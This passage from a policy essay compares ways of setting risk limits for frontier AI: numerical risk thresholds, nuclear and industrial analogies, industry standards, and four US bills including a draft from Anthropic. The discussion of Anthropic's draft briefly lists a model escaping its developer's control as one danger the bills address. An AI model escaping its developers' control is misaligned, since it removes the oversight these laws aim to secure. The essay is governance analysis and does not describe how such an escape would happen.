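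An administration that can hold back a model is a public authority with something like the final word. But the argument that it has more *right* to choose the limit than a company depends on people being able to see how it chooses and object. In September 2026 the group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over their testing of AI models. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports criticism that the agencies had revealed very little about how they test. Even the NRC's 45-day comment period on its radiation rules offers the public more chance to object. If nobody outside the agencies knows what a model has to do to pass, the public can't tell whether the limit is strict or loose, or whether it was set to favour a friendly company.

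### Could anyone set a number?

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies and regulators should work out explicit risk limits for AI, and that regulators should ultimately set them. Whoever sets a limit has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choose how cautious to be when all the estimates are doubtful. A company that settles these questions in advance will also find it harder to rationalize a release later, when its model is finished and a rival has just announced one.

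They recommend using a numerical risk limit to choose capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds, because estimates of a model's risk are too unreliable to simply compare with the limit. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals in a similar way, to decide what safeguards a reactor needs.

Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The chance that somebody succeeds in a given year is then about 1 in 1,000. If an authority decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to that, the model may improve each person's chances by no more than a tenth. This limit becomes the capability threshold, and the company can test whether a model exceeds it by comparing volunteers who have the model with volunteers who don't. A model that made people ten times as likely to succeed would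 add almost 1 in 100 to the yearly chance, so it would need safeguards that stopped about 99% of them from getting its help.

The weak point of the calculation is the number of attackers. If 1,000 people are trying, the threshold falls to a 1% improvement in each person's chances, whereas if ten are trying, the model could double those chances and stay within the limit. Nobody knows which figure is right. A company that writes "significantly help" into its policy relies on the same unknown number without stating it. If the company wrote out the calculation, an intelligence agency could correct the number of attackers, and a legislature could object to the 1 in 10,000.

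One could also borrow a limit from another industry. If each AI developer had to meet HSE's limit for an industrial site, the limit would allow ten developers, taken together, one disaster every 500 years that killed 50 or more people. Someone would have to decide whether that was strict enough, or whether the limit should cover the whole industry.

For much larger disasters, borrowed limits become almost impossible to use. Extending HSE's limit with a slope of −1 would allow an accident that kills a million people to happen once in 100 million years. With a slope of −2, it would be once in 2 trillion years, more than a hundred times the age of the universe. No test could show that a company met either limit.

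The comparison is still useful, because even a rough estimate can show a regulator that the risk is far enough above the limit to need explaining. In the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 5%. Spread over a century, that is about 1 in 2,000 a year, or 50,000 times the looser of the two limits for a million deaths. The researchers were guessing, but even if their guess was a thousand times too high, the risk would still be fifty times the limit.

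The best argument developers could give for a looser limit is that AI's benefits could be much larger than a chemical plant's. If a model led to cures for common cancers, holding it back for a year could lead to millions of preventable deaths, which a fixed limit would not account for. This is a serious argument, but it also makes the choice political, because the people who would benefit from the cures and those who would rather not take the risk are mostly not the developers' shareholders.

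### What industry could do for itself

The arguments for self-regulation are good reasons to keep technical details out of law, but they don't justify letting a company decide how much risk other people bear. A company can change its policy in weeks, while the FDA took almost three decades to make approval on a single trial its default, and AI changes faster than medicine. Developers also know their models better than officials do, and a clumsy rule written in 2026 might require safeguards that are pointless by 2028.

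A common industry standard would be better than a separate policy for each company. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' safety organisation, warned in 2025 that comparing a model's risks with those of other models could lead to "risk creep", and suggested that common practices might help. If every member had to keep the same safeguards, no member could use another's weaker safeguards as an excuse. A standards body could also revise its rules more often than a legislature could.

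But a committee of developers would choose the safety margin that suited developers as a group, without counting the public's losses. Its members would also have to worry about lawsuits like the one that followed the companies' public support for a slowdown. The ISO/IEC committees described earlier avoid some of these problems by having national bodies vote, and an AI standard would be more credible if people outside the industry could vote on it too.

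Checking safety claims is a more promising job for a new institution. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from assessors they have chosen. It proposes a central body to accredit evaluators, fund them and keep them independent. The Gujarat experiment suggests this arrangement could make a large difference, though somebody would still have to tell the evaluators what counts as a pass.

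### Four proposals in Congress

Four proposals in Washington, none of them law, would change who sets the limit for frontier AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and Trahan revised it in November. Senator Adam Schiff has proposed the MONITOR Act. Three members of the House released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The fourth is a draft that Anthropic gave lawmakers privately and Politico published in October.

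| Proposal | Who decides that a risk is too high | By what test |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | A licensed verifier judges the safeguards, and the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk; for a suspension, the risk must be imminent |
| MONITOR Act | A new federal regulator, before release | The regulator's conditions for approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Secretary | Safety standards set by the government |
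| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to act | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt |

The July version of FRONTIER has the most explicit test for ordinary times. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it requires the largest developers to hire an independent verifier licensed by a new Commerce Department official. The verifier judges whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

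Testing whether a model's expected benefits exceed its expected harm shows only whether the model is better than nothing, so a product can pass easily while being much more dangerous than it should be. The owner of the $20 billion plant chose a margin that left $100 million a year of expected harm. If the plant brought society $150 million a year after its costs, it would pass, although spending another $23 million on safety would prevent $90 million of harm. The plant would fail a rule like ALARP, which depends on whether the next precaution is worth its price. The test also allows very large risks when the expected benefits are large. A model expected to bring $1 trillion of benefits could pass with almost a 10% chance of a $10 trillion disaster.

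The bill's fines may not impress the companies it covers. A developer has to hire a verifier only if it earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI over three years. That is at least $9 million a day, while the penalty for breaking the verification rules is at most $1 million per violation per day. (Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and could be a crime.)

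In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk. A verifier who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the company challenged it. No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way, so officials could no longer improvise by using export law.

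But an emergency power can't replace an ordinary limit. A plant with a 1 in 200 chance of disaster each year is ten times as dangerous as it should be, but on any given day nobody would call the disaster imminent. The same could be true of a model that slightly raises the risk of a biological attack for as long as people use it.

Anthropic's draft relies on that kind of test alone. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic confirmed the draft and called its policies sensible.

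To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft bill doesn't tell it to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead. This would bias the court towards allowing models, whereas the FDA tends to overlook the harm of delay.

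Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. A lawyer quoted by Hashim predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI. Hashim considers its provisions on security, models that escape and AI that automates AI research better than FRONTIER's. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

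The argument for involving a court is stronger than the draft's critics allow, because an official who can block any model can also use that power to punish a company that has annoyed the president. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch. But a court can protect a company from that without deciding everything from scratch. FRONTIER would let the Secretary act first, put the burden of proof on the Secretary at a hearing, and then allow an appeal to the courts. That seems a better balance when the harm could be enormous and a few weeks' delay can be made up.

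MONITOR would go further and require approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. It would shift the burden of proof to the company, which would have to show that its model was safe enough before selling it, as a drug manufacturer must. It also carries the FDA's main danger, that officials will be too slow to approve something valuable. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations for testing.

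The SAFE AI Act comes closest to having a public authority set the limit. The government would write safety standards and place its own evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself". That is a little too strong, since Boeing does much of its own certification work, but the FAA writes the standard. Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says more modestly that companies should be able to show they have done the necessary work, and that outsiders should check it.

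The draft would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties. That would give them a financial reason to go beyond the standards, but only to avoid damages they could pay. It would let officials require companies to state and keep to a maximum rate at which their models' capabilities may grow. None of the other bills deals directly with the pace of development. A common limit would remove some of the advantage of rushing without requiring competitors to agree, though it would not bind developers in China.

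Unlike the July version of FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft, the three bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. This gives some protection if the federal limit is too loose, since California could still set a stricter one.

None of the four proposals sets a limit on how likely a disaster may be. Under FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft, a verifier or a judge would have to work out that limit case by case from words such as "material" and "imminent". Under SAFE, officials could state a limit when they write the standards, and people could then argue about it. But most of SAFE's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Until then, the Secretary would have emergency powers but no standard to measure a model against.
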